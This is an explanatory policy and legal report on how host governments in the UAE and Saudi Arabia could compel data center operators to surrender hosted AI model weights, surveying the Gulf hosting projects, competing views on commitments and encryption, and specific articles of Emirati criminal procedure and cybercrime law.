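# Lawful access and legal compulsion of data center operators in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

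## How a host state can reach a model stored on its territory

Lawful access is access to data or computer systems that a state obtains under its own law, with or without a court order. Legal compulsion is an order that a person or company must obey or face a penalty, such as a fine, prosecution or the loss of a licence. Police and security services in many countries use such powers on telephone companies, banks and cloud providers, mostly to obtain people's messages or records. American AI companies are now placing computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose governments could use the same kind of power to obtain the AI model itself.

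A data center abroad operates under the law of the host state, the country where it stands. That law may allow the government to compel companies to disclose data or change how they run the site, a concern the Washington think tank Brookings described in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026). Brookings treated this as a separate risk from espionage, missile attack and growing dependence on a foreign partner. It left comparing individual countries' laws to later papers.

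### The hosting projects

American companies look abroad partly because building at home has become harder. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects. The Gulf states have cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build, and sovereign wealth to invest.

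The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, designed for 5 gigawatts of electric power, the usual measure of a data center's size. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco among the American partners. The first 200 megawatts were due this year, but later phases will probably spread across several sites because of the Iran war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon said in August that AWS would open its first cloud region, a group of data centers that customers use as one location, in December. AWS also plans to offer up to 50 megawatts by 2028 with Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain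 is adding 84 megawatts with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Microsoft promised a Saudi region for November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November*, 2026), but on 28 November the software firm iFynx still listed it as "soon" on an Arabic status page on Azure in Saudi Arabia (2026). Microsoft also plans to spend more than $10 billion through 2030 across Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE (TradeArabia, *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion*, 2026). Oracle is opening more centers in both countries and is wary of publishing their locations (Nagraj, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Google Cloud is also entering the market, according to the law firm BCLP (*The Gulf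 Data Centre Opportunity and Legal Landscape in the GCC*, 2026).

Much of this capacity is still planned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 23 November, lists that cluster as under construction and projects the full gigawatt for early 2028. A site's power capacity also doesn't determine which models will run there, since a developer can keep its strongest model at home and send an older or smaller one abroad. But developers will have to send some models if the centers are to do what their backers intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a cluster that could provide computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius, and machines in Abu Dhabi can answer a user's question only if they have a copy of the model.

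### Model weights, and why one copy is enough

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, which the developer stores as files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, uses the term for all the learnable parameters produced by training on massive datasets. The report calls weights an AI organization's "crown jewels" because training takes large amounts of data, computing power and skilled work, but anyone who has the files, suitable chips and ordinary engineering skill can then run the model. They can also train it further, for example so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't see what they do or shut down their copy.

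A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. SecurityWeek pointed out that an advanced intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unaltered, so the owner may never notice. A stolen chip, by contrast, leaves an empty slot. A court can order the return of a building or put a price on it, but an order to return a file can't assure the owner that no other copy exists.

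A copy of a model does not give its holder the knowledge of how to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with techniques and design know-how, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads and generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact. A copy also loses value as developers release better models. It is useless without chips, but that limit matters less in the Gulf because the chips are already there. Epoch AI judges that the chips at Stargate UAE probably belong to G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project.

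Developers can encrypt a model's weights so that someone who steals a drive cannot read them without the key. But an ordinary chip cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them and hold them in memory to run the model. A person who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them.

### The parties to a hosting arrangement

Several parties stand between a host state and the weights. The developer owns the model and is the tenant, the customer whose data or model is stored in the data center. The operator runs the data center or the cloud service in it and has physical or technical access to the machines. Its administrators install software, assign storage and repair faults, sometimes from another country. A local company may own the land and building and supply the power, cooling and guards. All of these companies act through employees, and those who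 work on site are subject to the host state's law. Some are its citizens, and the foreigners generally need its permission to stay.

In practice, these roles can overlap. G42 was to build Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. OpenAI would therefore be both a tenant and a joint operator, while someone else probably owns the chips. Brookings expects the risk to vary with whether an American or a foreign cloud company operates the site, what kind of work the machines do, and how closely the host state's aims match those of the United States.

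A state needs to compel a company only if the company might refuse. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, The Straits Times reported, and a Saudi state fund owns Humain. Where the state or one of its senior security officials controls the site's owner, an instruction from above could secure access without a formal order, leaving the tenant's lawyers nothing to contest. This is an inference from who controls the companies, not evidence that either government has done this or intends to.

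### The forms compulsion can take

A host state can apply pressure in at least seven ways. Countries differ in which of these their laws provide for, which authority may use them, and whether a judge must approve first.

- A production order tells a person or company to hand over specified data. The recipient finds and copies the files.
- In a search and seizure, officers enter the site and take the machines or copy what is on them, whether or not the company cooperates.
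- An order to assist or decrypt obliges the recipient to do something for the authorities, such as supplying a key, unlocking an account or setting up a means of access.
- A licence condition attaches a standing duty to the right to do business, for example a duty to admit inspectors or answer a regulator's requests. A company that refuses can lose the licence.
- Emergency requisition gives the state temporary use of private property in a war or disaster, with or without the owner's consent.
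- Expropriation transfers ownership to the state, usually with a duty to pay compensation.
- Pressure on employees means threatening a person who holds a password or a door card with arrest, a travel ban or the loss of a residence permit. It may rest on a statute or on nothing at all.

A state may need to combine methods to obtain a model's weights. Officers who seize an encrypted drive cannot read the weights on it until they get the key, through a decryption order or from a frightened administrator. The methods also differ in how much the tenant sees. A raid that takes the tenant's machines offline is hard to hide, but an operator can comply with a production order quietly, and the law may forbid it to tell the tenant.

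A host state could order a data center operator to run the model for a ministry, or to record what particular users type into it, without demanding the weights. Brookings' phrase about governments that make companies "alter operations" covers both kinds of order. The developer would still lose control over how people use its model.

Emergency powers in the Gulf deserve more attention now than they did two years ago. The Straits Times reports that since the Iran war began in February, Emirati officials have considered air defenses and underground halls for the AI campus, and have discussed putting facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. These plans are meant to protect the facilities, but a government that defends a data center as critical infrastructure in wartime also has reason to want influence over how its computers are used.

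### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may make rules that apply abroad, such as a tax on its citizens' overseas income or a ban on its companies bribing officials in another country. But it generally needs the other state's consent to enforce its rules there by entering a building, seizing a machine or arresting a person.

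The standard authority is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. When the *Lotus* put in at Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer of the watch. The Court found no rule of international law that prevented Turkey from applying its criminal law to the collision. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore. Later treaties changed the law on collisions at sea, but the limit on enforcement abroad survived.

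A Gulf data center is on the host state's territory, which limits what the United States can do there. The United States can regulate the American companies involved and attach conditions to chip exports. Under the CLOUD Act, it can also require a provider within its jurisdiction to produce data that the provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. It can punish breaches at home, where the companies have their headquarters, money and executives. But it cannot post an inspector at a site in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh unless the host state agrees. Lawfare has noted that US regulators could set data center security standards for facility access and personnel screening, but have fewer tools overseas, where they lack jurisdiction. Washington can bargain instead. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Such a deal gives the host state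 a reason to act as Washington wishes, but it doesn't give American officials any power of their own at the site.

The host state can order a developer in California to hand over a model, but the order may be hard to enforce if the developer has no staff, office or money in the country. The machines are within the state's reach, as are the operator's local subsidiary, the building's owner and the people on shift, so the state will tend to direct its demands locally.

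The UAE has financial free zones, including the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), with their own civil and commercial law and courts. These zones are still Emirati territory, so a company that sets up in one remains in the host state. BCLP notes that an operator with a presence in both the DIFC and mainland Dubai has to follow two sets of rules, and that a company in a free zone may still need a mainland licence for government work. BCLP describes Saudi Arabia as having a single system.

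### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American developer stores the encrypted weights of its best model on a data center campus in the Gulf. The developer keeps the key in the United States and releases it to the machines when they load the model. An American cloud company, the operator, runs the machines through a local subsidiary that needs a licence to do business. A local company owns the site and employs the guards and the technicians who replace failed drives and chips. A host-state authority then demands a copy of the weights.

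The local company can open the doors and hand over drives, but the drives are encrypted. The operator's administrators control the machines that run the model, so they may be able to obtain the weights in usable form. The developer has the key and is beyond the reach of the host state's police, though it may have contracts and revenue in the country that it does not want to lose. Whether the state can obtain the model depends largely on what the three companies arrange before anyone makes a demand, especially whether the administrators work on the campus or connect from the United States, and whether the operator can read the machines' memory. If the order goes to the operator or the local company and forbids them to disclose it, the developer may not learn that there is an order to contest until it discovers a copy of the model running somewhere else.

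## Four views on whether promises can restrain the host state

The developer in that example could have asked for promises in advance: a term in its contract with the operator, an assurance from the host government, or a treaty between that government and Washington. People who follow the Gulf data centers disagree about what such promises are worth. Some think they are worth little because the state controls the site. Others expect the Gulf states to keep their word because breaking it would harm them too much. Critics of American power object that the United States compels companies too. Some engineers and policy researchers care less about law than about what the operator can hand over.

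Most of these people were not thinking about model weights. Human rights groups worry about dissidents' messages, and American officials worry about chips reaching China. Their arguments don't necessarily apply to weights, because a government may treat an American company's most valuable file quite differently from a critic's emails.

### Whoever controls the territory prevails

Human rights groups made this argument before the current AI projects began, mostly about Saudi Arabia. In May 2023, 18 of them called on Microsoft to suspend its plans for a data center there, in a statement that Human Rights Watch published as *Saudi Arabia* (2023). Joey Shea, the organization's Saudi Arabia researcher, said the government's history of violating privacy posed "a grave danger to data stored within its borders."

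The groups argued that the Saudi data protection law gives government agencies sweeping access to personal data, and that prosecutors could use vague cybercrime offences to force Microsoft to hand over what its users store. They also accused the authorities of spying on critics outside the law, citing spyware that the Canadian research center Citizen Lab had found on a Saudi activist's phone. A company's promise to contest improper orders does not protect users from surveillance carried out without an order.

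Microsoft had replied to Human Rights Watch's questions and mentioned its commitment to the Trusted Cloud Principles, a set of industry pledges on government requests for data. But it asked to keep its answers off the record. The groups wanted it to state publicly which kinds of request it would refuse. Human Rights Watch (2021) had earlier asked Google how it would respond to requests that were legal under Saudi law but fell short of human rights standards. Many companies promise to hand over data only when the law requires it, but this gives customers very little protection if the law requires extensive disclosure.

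Amazon got similar questions in 2024, after AWS announced its Saudi region. The digital rights group Access Now asked AWS how it would protect people's data from unlawful government access, and called the reply "brief, inadequate, and dismissive." In the group's *Bad for human rights and for business*, its Middle East policy director, Marwa Fatafta, described Saudi Arabia as "a country that has zero respect for privacy."

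A treaty is a stronger promise than a company policy because the host state makes it. In a data embassy, the host agrees by treaty to treat a data center, or part of one, as subject to another state's law. In *Data embassies*, Nighat (2026), of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, called the idea "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control." Estonia opened the best-known data embassy, in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement. It had a stable host, and European Union law protected both sides. Nighat doubts that newer arrangements will have that support. They depend on the treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies running the machines, and losing any one of these would defeat them.

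American security researchers focus on model weights. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported around the time of the 2024 US election that Yusuf Mahmood of RAND considered them "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Brookings argues that because data centers are expensive to move, a host state gains leverage over its tenants as they build. A developer may have to put up with much more after construction than before it, when it could still have walked away.

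In the UAE, many of the promises come from G42, which the national security adviser controls. A report by minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee repeats a US intelligence finding that the Emirati government tracked people through a social media app that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, used to run. On this account, a promise by G42 to resist the Emirati security services would commit their chief to resisting his own agencies.

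This evidence is stronger on how the two states treat their critics than on how they would treat a large American company. A government risks little by spying on an exile, but it could lose its whole AI program by taking OpenAI's best model. Brookings asks which assets can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than concluding that the risks make foreign hosting unacceptable.

### The Gulf states have too much to lose

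Emirati officials argue mostly from self-interest. The UAE may well have the power to take a model, but if it did so, it would gain only a copy that soon goes out of date and would lose chip supplies and customers it hopes to keep for decades.

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging" (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He put the UAE's planned investment in the United States at $1.4 trillion over ten years, and compared this commitment to the country's decision to leave OPEC, the oil producers' group, after nearly 60 years. He said the future of AI belongs to countries "willing to invest, to commit, and to be held accountable."

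The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a set of "interlocking commitments" that back this up. Together with two that came from other announcements, they are:

| Commitment | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (2024) | G42 and Microsoft, in consultation with both governments | Cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI |
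| Pax Silica Declaration (January 2026) | The UAE, the United States and other governments | Secure supply chains for AI, chips and minerals |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42, under the guidance of both governments | Access controls, staff screening and monitoring around American chips |
| Common Operating Picture | G42, voluntarily | Live tracking of where American chips are and who uses them |
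| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | The UAE and other governments | Safeguarding sensitive AI technology |

G42 set out the Regulated Technology Environment when it announced its plans for tracking chips. The last entry comes from The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba had also promised regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments.

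American officials have welcomed these steps. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the tracking system could give US policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. He also called it "a voluntary framework," so G42 could presumably end it. Peng Xiao said G42 had spent more than two years showing that it could be "a reliable and trusted partner to our American counterparts."

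The commitments mainly concern outsiders, such as a Chinese company renting the chips or a smuggler moving them. The embassy says the wider partnership sets a benchmark for securing AI models as well as chips, but it mentions no promise by the UAE to give up the powers its courts or security services have over a data center. A developer worried about legal compulsion would need that promise.

The UAE has made such a promise before. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium on its territory, which other states insist is a sovereign right. Al Otaiba pointed to the nuclear program again this July in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, along with the advanced American weapons the UAE operates. The embassy's other example is a US customs post in Abu Dhabi, where American officers inspect travelers and enforce US law with the host's consent.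 The nuclear agreement and the customs post show that the UAE will limit its own powers when it wants something enough. But copying is harder to detect than enrichment, because a copied file may leave no trace, while an enrichment plant is a large building that inspectors can look for. The threat of losing American business deters copying only if Washington is likely to find out. G42's tracking system might reveal a stolen model running on the chips it monitors, but would probably miss one running elsewhere.

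#### How much leverage the chips give Washington

The argument from self-interest also depends on the United States being able to cut off something the UAE needs. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expected the 2025 deals to deepen the Gulf's reliance on American hardware and software if Washington enforced tight security rules. Washington has since loosened the rules. In July the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category of favored trading partners that includes many NATO allies. It also approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without individual licences.

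Lawyers and foreign policy analysts read the change differently. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the bureau presented it partly as recognition of the UAE's commitments to protect American technology. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, clarified that the licence exceptions apply only to recipients the bureau has approved by name, contrary to press reports that controlled goods no longer needed a licence. The bureau can presumably withdraw that approval.

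Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the United States gave away much of its control. When the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. Those requirements were conditions of export licences, which approved Emirati buyers no longer need. The article concludes that model weights may become harder to protect from theft because Washington now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver" in the Gulf. It found no new Emirati security commitments in return, though officials had reportedly promised that Americans would come to own most of G42.

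The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The US government can still impose a heavy penalty by refusing to supply a company, but it has given up some of the routine conditions that would have helped it detect a smaller breach. Stopping future shipments also would not affect chips already in Abu Dhabi, which would keep running a copied model.

The UAE also appears to be keeping other options open. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged realism about the country's "vested interests in hedging its bets between the United States and China." *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in the French developer Mistral as well as in Stargate UAE, and that an Abu Dhabi university built its K2 Think model on Qwen, an open model from China's Alibaba. None of this breaks a promise, but the UAE would have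 less to fear from losing one supplier if it had others.

Saudi Arabia has made fewer public commitments. The National (2026) reported in January that Helberg said talks on Saudi Arabia joining Pax Silica were in the "early stages," and the newspaper's November report did not list the kingdom among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. The kingdom clearly wants the business, however. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) presents the Gulf states as partners in building AI's physical infrastructure, and AGSI says Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both seeking the work that American labs may send abroad. That rivalry gives each state some reason for restraint, since a developer that loses trust in one can take its next project to the other.

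Both states also offer legal arrangements meant to reassure foreign tenants. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* presents their "digital embassy" proposals as a way for foreign governments and companies to keep data under their own national law. When G42 launched its version in January, Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister, promised governance in which "law and infrastructure are not in tension, but in alignment."

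### Every state compels companies

Some writers think the worry about Gulf governments is selective. Nearly every government can order a company on its territory to produce data, and American orders under the CLOUD Act reach even data stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal official at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement, though he said it had not happened. The same year Britain, a close American ally, reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users.

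*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* applies this argument to the Gulf projects themselves. Building data centers at home does not free a country from the law of the operator's home state. For the UAE, the foreign government with some control over the data centers is the American one, since G42 got Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models only after accepting conditions that made "American permission a precondition" for infrastructure that the UAE calls sovereign.

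Nighat similarly objects that Saudi Arabia's plans to host other countries' data would rely on "American chips, American cloud platforms, and American software." Even Estonia's data embassy had help from Microsoft and Dell EMC. Nighat uses the term "sovereignty-as-a-service," from the researchers Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, for selling countries independence on a supplier's terms. If a government moves its files from Virginia to Riyadh but keeps the same American cloud company, the United States may still be able to demand them, and Saudi Arabia may be able to as well.

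AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* describes Gulf partnerships as a practical way for European countries to expand their computing capacity and diversify their providers. This makes sense only if those countries see reliance on American suppliers as a risk too.

Brookings accepts part of this argument, warning that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that do not always match American interests. Human rights groups would answer that the limits on a power matter more than its existence. A company that receives an order in the United States can usually contest it before an independent judge, and journalists can report on the case. The groups complained that Saudi Arabia lacked such legal protections. Whether the same is true of the UAE, and of orders to companies rather than prosecutions of critics, depends on the details of each country's law.

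The objection also matters less to an American developer than to a European government, because the developer is already subject to US orders wherever it stores its model. Hosting in the Gulf exposes it to another government's orders as well. The fact that Washington also compels companies is a fair reply to the claim that the Gulf is uniquely dangerous, but it does not make weights stored in Abu Dhabi any safer.

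### What the operator can hand over matters more

An operator that cannot read a model cannot give anyone a readable copy, even if the law requires it. So some people would put less effort into negotiating promises and more into keeping encryption keys and trusted staff beyond the host state's reach.

A June roundtable held by IBM on Saudi digital sovereignty focused on who controls the infrastructure, models, operations and keys "when conditions change," and no longer just on where data is stored, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IBM* (2026). But a Saudi ministry that accepts this reasoning will want the keys in Saudi Arabia, for the same reason that an American developer wants them in the United States. If both sides consider the keys decisive, the negotiation will be about the keys.

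The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to favor American-operated cloud services over sales of hardware alone when it promotes AI exports to countries that are not close allies. It considers cloud services "more secure," among other advantages. When a customer rents computing time from an American company instead of buying chips, the company keeps control of the chips, including who can touch them. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, finds that the Emirati and Saudi deals differ in how much operational control American companies have and how much sovereignty the host keeps. The same AI model could therefore be more exposed at one site than at another, even under identical laws.

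G42 also favors technical safeguards. Talal Al Kaissi, its chief global affairs officer, said that trust must be "engineered directly into the compute layer." The company plans to screen staff, limit who can enter or log in, record what they do, and use cryptography to track how customers use the chips. These are sensible defenses against an outsider or a dishonest employee, but they do less against an order from the Emirati state, because G42 would run them itself. The developer also needs protection from the operator, or at least an operator whose managers and key holders live outside the UAE.

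Moving staff abroad does not fully protect data from the host state either. Human Rights Watch recalls that in 2019 US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia, accusing them of looking up Saudi dissidents' personal data. Both had worked in the United States. A government can recruit or pay an administrator in another country, or pressure relatives at home. This is presumably why Human Rights Watch asked Google how it would vet the people with access to its Saudi cloud region, in addition to asking about legal requests.

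The host state can also change the rules. It could make local key storage a condition of the operator's licence, or refuse to permit a service that its authorities cannot inspect. Keeping the keys abroad would still give the developer a valuable chance to refuse, because the state would have to make its demand to someone outside its territory. The developer could shut the site down and accept the loss before anyone obtained a usable copy.

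### Where the views part

Many of these people hold more than one of the views. Nighat distrusts data embassies and American cloud companies alike, and G42 offers governments both legal agreements and engineering. Their disagreements come down to questions about law and fact:

- **What does local law permit?** Human Rights Watch describes Saudi powers as sweeping and vague, while those who object to singling out the Gulf regard such powers as normal. The answer depends on which authorities may make demands, whether they need a judge's approval, and whether a company can appeal.
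- **Do those powers reach model weights?** Legislators mostly had messages, customer records and illegal content in mind. A demand for a trained model might fall within the same words or outside them, and an order to supply a key or run the model might need a separate power.
- **Which state's order wins?** An American operator in the Gulf could receive a local order to produce the weights and an American order to keep them from leaving its control. Its managers would have to disobey one government.
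- **What can contracts and treaties do?** Emirati officials expect their commitments to hold, and Nighat expects data embassies to fail when the host's interests change. Much turns on whether a tenant could stop a demand in advance, or only claim compensation once the state has a copy.
- **How have the two states used their powers so far?** The rights groups' examples mostly concern dissidents, and the UAE's examples concern nuclear technology and weapons. Neither set shows how Emirati or Saudi authorities treat a foreign company that holds something they want and refuses to hand it over.

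## What Emirati law lets authorities demand

Under the UAE's criminal procedure law, a prosecutor does not need a judge's approval to search a data center's computers or to order whoever holds a wanted item to hand it over. The security agencies appear to have wider powers, but those are harder to trace to a specific article of law.

Federal criminal law applies in all seven emirates of the UAE, although Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own courts and prosecutors. Most of the relevant statutes are federal decree-laws, which the president issues after the cabinet approves them. Article numbers follow the English translations on the government's legislation website as of September 2025.

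### Searches and orders to hand things over

The UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (38) of 2022 Promulgating the Criminal Procedures Law* (2022) took effect in March 2023. Federal Decree 45 of 2023 amended it, according to Horizlaw's legal summary, *Federal Law No. 38/2022 on Criminal Procedure*.

Under Article 72, a prosecutor may search any place and seize objects that probably played a part in a crime, along with anything else that may help reveal the truth. Homes have some extra protection, which does not extend to data centers. Article 73 allows a prosecutor to search devices, networks, information systems and programs "whenever the investigation so requires," and to appoint experts to do the work. Under Article 76, a prosecutor can order anyone who possesses an item to submit it for seizure or review.

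These powers extend beyond suspects, so a prosecutor investigating one user could search machines that serve many other customers, even if nobody accuses the operator or the developer of anything.

The law lets a prosecutor demand a model only as part of a criminal investigation, not merely because a ministry wants it. But some Emirati offences are so broad that this limit may not protect an AI company very well. *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) makes it a crime to publish material online with intent to mock the state or damage its reputation (Article 25). It also punishes spreading false news, including reports "contrary to what has been announced officially" (Article 52). If a user posted such material and a chatbot had written it, prosecutors could argue that they needed to examine the chatbot.

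Article 5 of the criminal procedure law makes the prosecution part of the judicial authority. If an operator's contract promises to disclose a customer's data only on the order of a judicial authority, a prosecutor's order may therefore be enough, even if no judge has seen it. A developer that wants a judge involved would need the contract to specify a court order, although the operator would still have to obey a prosecutor who didn't have one.

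To monitor communications, a prosecutor also needs permission from the Attorney General, who heads the prosecution service and is not a judge. This rule might cover recording people's messages to a chatbot as they type them, but it would not cover copying a stored file.

Police officers can also seize evidence (Article 61) and seal a site or post guards there (Article 60). The law calls officers with these powers judicial police. The minister of justice, or the head of an emirate's judicial body, can give the same status to other public employees for offences connected with their work (Article 35). The people who arrive at a data center may therefore come from a regulator or another agency.

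The table sets out the main powers, none of which requires a judge's approval in advance. The last is in the cybercrime law and the others in the criminal procedure law.

| Power | Who may use it | Ground | Formal way to object | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a place and seize items (Art. 72) | Prosecutor | Possible evidence of a crime | Ask the prosecutor to return the items (Arts. 77–78) | Officers can search without its help |
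| Search computers and networks (Art. 73) | Prosecutor or appointed experts | The investigation requires it | None in the article | Experts can search without its help |
| Monitor communications (Art. 73) | Prosecutor, with the Attorney General's approval | A criminal investigation | None in the article | No penalty in the article |
| Order someone to hand over an item (Art. 76) | Prosecutor | Need to seize or review the item | None in the article | Same penalty as for refusing to testify |
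| Seal a site or post guards (Art. 60) | Judicial police | Traces of a crime at the site | Grievance to a judge, sent through the prosecution | No penalty in the article |
| Freeze or manage suspicious property (Arts. 115–116) | Prosecution or court | A link between the property and a crime | Grievance to a court | No penalty in the articles |
| Remove or block content (cybercrime law, Arts. 62–64) | Cybersecurity authorities | Illegal content or false data | Grievance to the authority, then a federal court | Fine of 300,000 to 1 million dirhams |

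Under Article 115, prosecutors can use their power over suspicious property without telling the owner, and can appoint anyone they choose to manage it. If they treated a data center as the proceeds of a crime, or as associated with one, their manager would presumably gain control of the whole site, including its machines. Anyone who acquired rights in the property in good faith keeps them. A court must rule on a grievance within 14 working days, and nobody can appeal the ruling. An owner who loses normally has to wait three months before filing another.

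### Refusing, objecting and telling the customer

A company that disobeys an Article 76 order faces the penalty for refusing to testify, which another statute sets. Its employees risk more, because a prosecutor can have a witness arrested for failing to appear without a lawful excuse (Article 91). If prosecutors accuse an administrator of an offence, they can also ban that person from leaving the country (Article 99). They can hold the accused for seven days and then for up to 14 more, three weeks in total, before a judge has to review the detention, provided there is enough evidence and the offence carries more than a fine (Articles 103 and 107).

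The law's rules on investigation contain no procedure for challenging an Article 76 order in court before obeying it. They do contain such a procedure for sealed premises and frozen property, which suggests the omission matters. An operator would probably have to persuade the prosecutor to withdraw the order, or refuse to comply and defend itself afterward. The rules protect papers an accused person gives to a defense lawyer (Article 75) but provide no similar protection for trade secrets.

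If the authorities seize a developer's drives, the developer can ask the prosecutor to return them, as can anyone else who claims a right over them (Article 77). The prosecutor can return them before the trial unless the case requires them or they are subject to confiscation (Article 78). Drives that no one reclaims within five years of the end of the case become state property (Article 84). Getting the drives back is of limited use, since the prosecutor could keep a copy of the model.

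It is less clear whether the operator may warn the developer. Article 67 makes investigations confidential. It binds prosecutors, their clerks and experts, and others who take part because of their official role, so it would bind an operator's engineer whom a prosecutor appoints as an expert. It does not obviously bind a company that only receives an order. But Article 63 makes it an offence to disclose information about searched items, learned because of the search, to a person with no standing in the matter. The developer could argue that it has standing because it owns the files, but an employee deciding whether to send the email could not be sure that a court would agree.

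The cybercrime law adds to the risk. Under Article 45, using technology to disclose confidential information from one's work without authorization carries at least six months in prison, a fine of 200,000 to 1 million dirhams (about $54,000 to $272,000), or both. Under Article 7, disclosing confidential government data without permission carries at least seven years in prison. The law defines government entities to include any company in which the state holds 25% or more, so the unpublished records of a data center company with that much state ownership could count as government data. A technician there who forwarded a confidential order to an American developer might risk seven years or more in prison. Neither statute gives an operator an express right to notify its customer.

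### The cybercrime law's own orders

Orders under the cybercrime law control what people can see online, and none requires anyone to produce data. Authorities responsible for cybersecurity can order someone to correct or remove content, a platform to disable access to it, or an internet provider to block a website or account. They can do this on their own initiative or at the request of the Attorney General's office (Article 62).

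These orders could still affect a hosted model. Illegal content includes anything that would harm the UAE's interests or its friendly relations with other countries, or reduce public confidence in a government body. The authorities could order a chatbot's provider to remove such material, and to comply, the provider might have to change how the model answers. Their authority over a company that only runs the building and machines is less clear, because the law defines a service provider as someone who gives users access to the information network, which may or may not include a data center operator.

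Someone who receives an order has three working days to file a grievance with the authority that issued it. The authority then has a week to reply, and if it does not, the grievance is considered rejected. The recipient can then appeal to a federal court in Abu Dhabi, which considers the appeal in private and issues a final decision within seven days (Article 63). Filing a grievance or appeal does not delay the order, because a pending challenge is no defense to a charge of disobeying it. A contract, code of conduct or other law that prevents the recipient from complying is no defense either (Article 64). A hosting agreement that forbids the operator to interfere with the developer's service would therefore not excuse the operator from liability.

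The fine for refusing, 300,000 to 1 million dirhams (about $82,000 to $272,000), is small for a cloud company. More seriously, Article 71 lists refusal among the crimes against the security of the state. Under Article 58, a manager who knew about a company's offence can personally face the same penalty if they contributed to it by failing to carry out their duties.

Two other articles affect developers who might want to delete their weights remotely as soon as police arrive. Article 18 makes it a crime for anyone who runs an information system to conceal or tamper with digital evidence of a cybercrime in order to impede investigators. The penalty is at least six months in prison, a fine of at least 200,000 dirhams, or both. Deleting weights would violate the article only if it was done with that intent and the weights were evidence of an offence under this law. Emirati police could not immediately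 detain an engineer who deleted the weights from California, though they could more easily question colleagues in Abu Dhabi. But Article 69 extends the law to acts abroad that affect the UAE's security or interests, so the engineer might have to avoid traveling there.

Article 16 punishes people who use encryption to commit a cybercrime or hide evidence of one, but the law does not ban encryption itself. A developer that encrypts its model as a routine precaution against theft should therefore be outside that article. A prosecutor could still demand the key as an item under the criminal procedure law, though whether a key or a model counts as such an item is a separate question.

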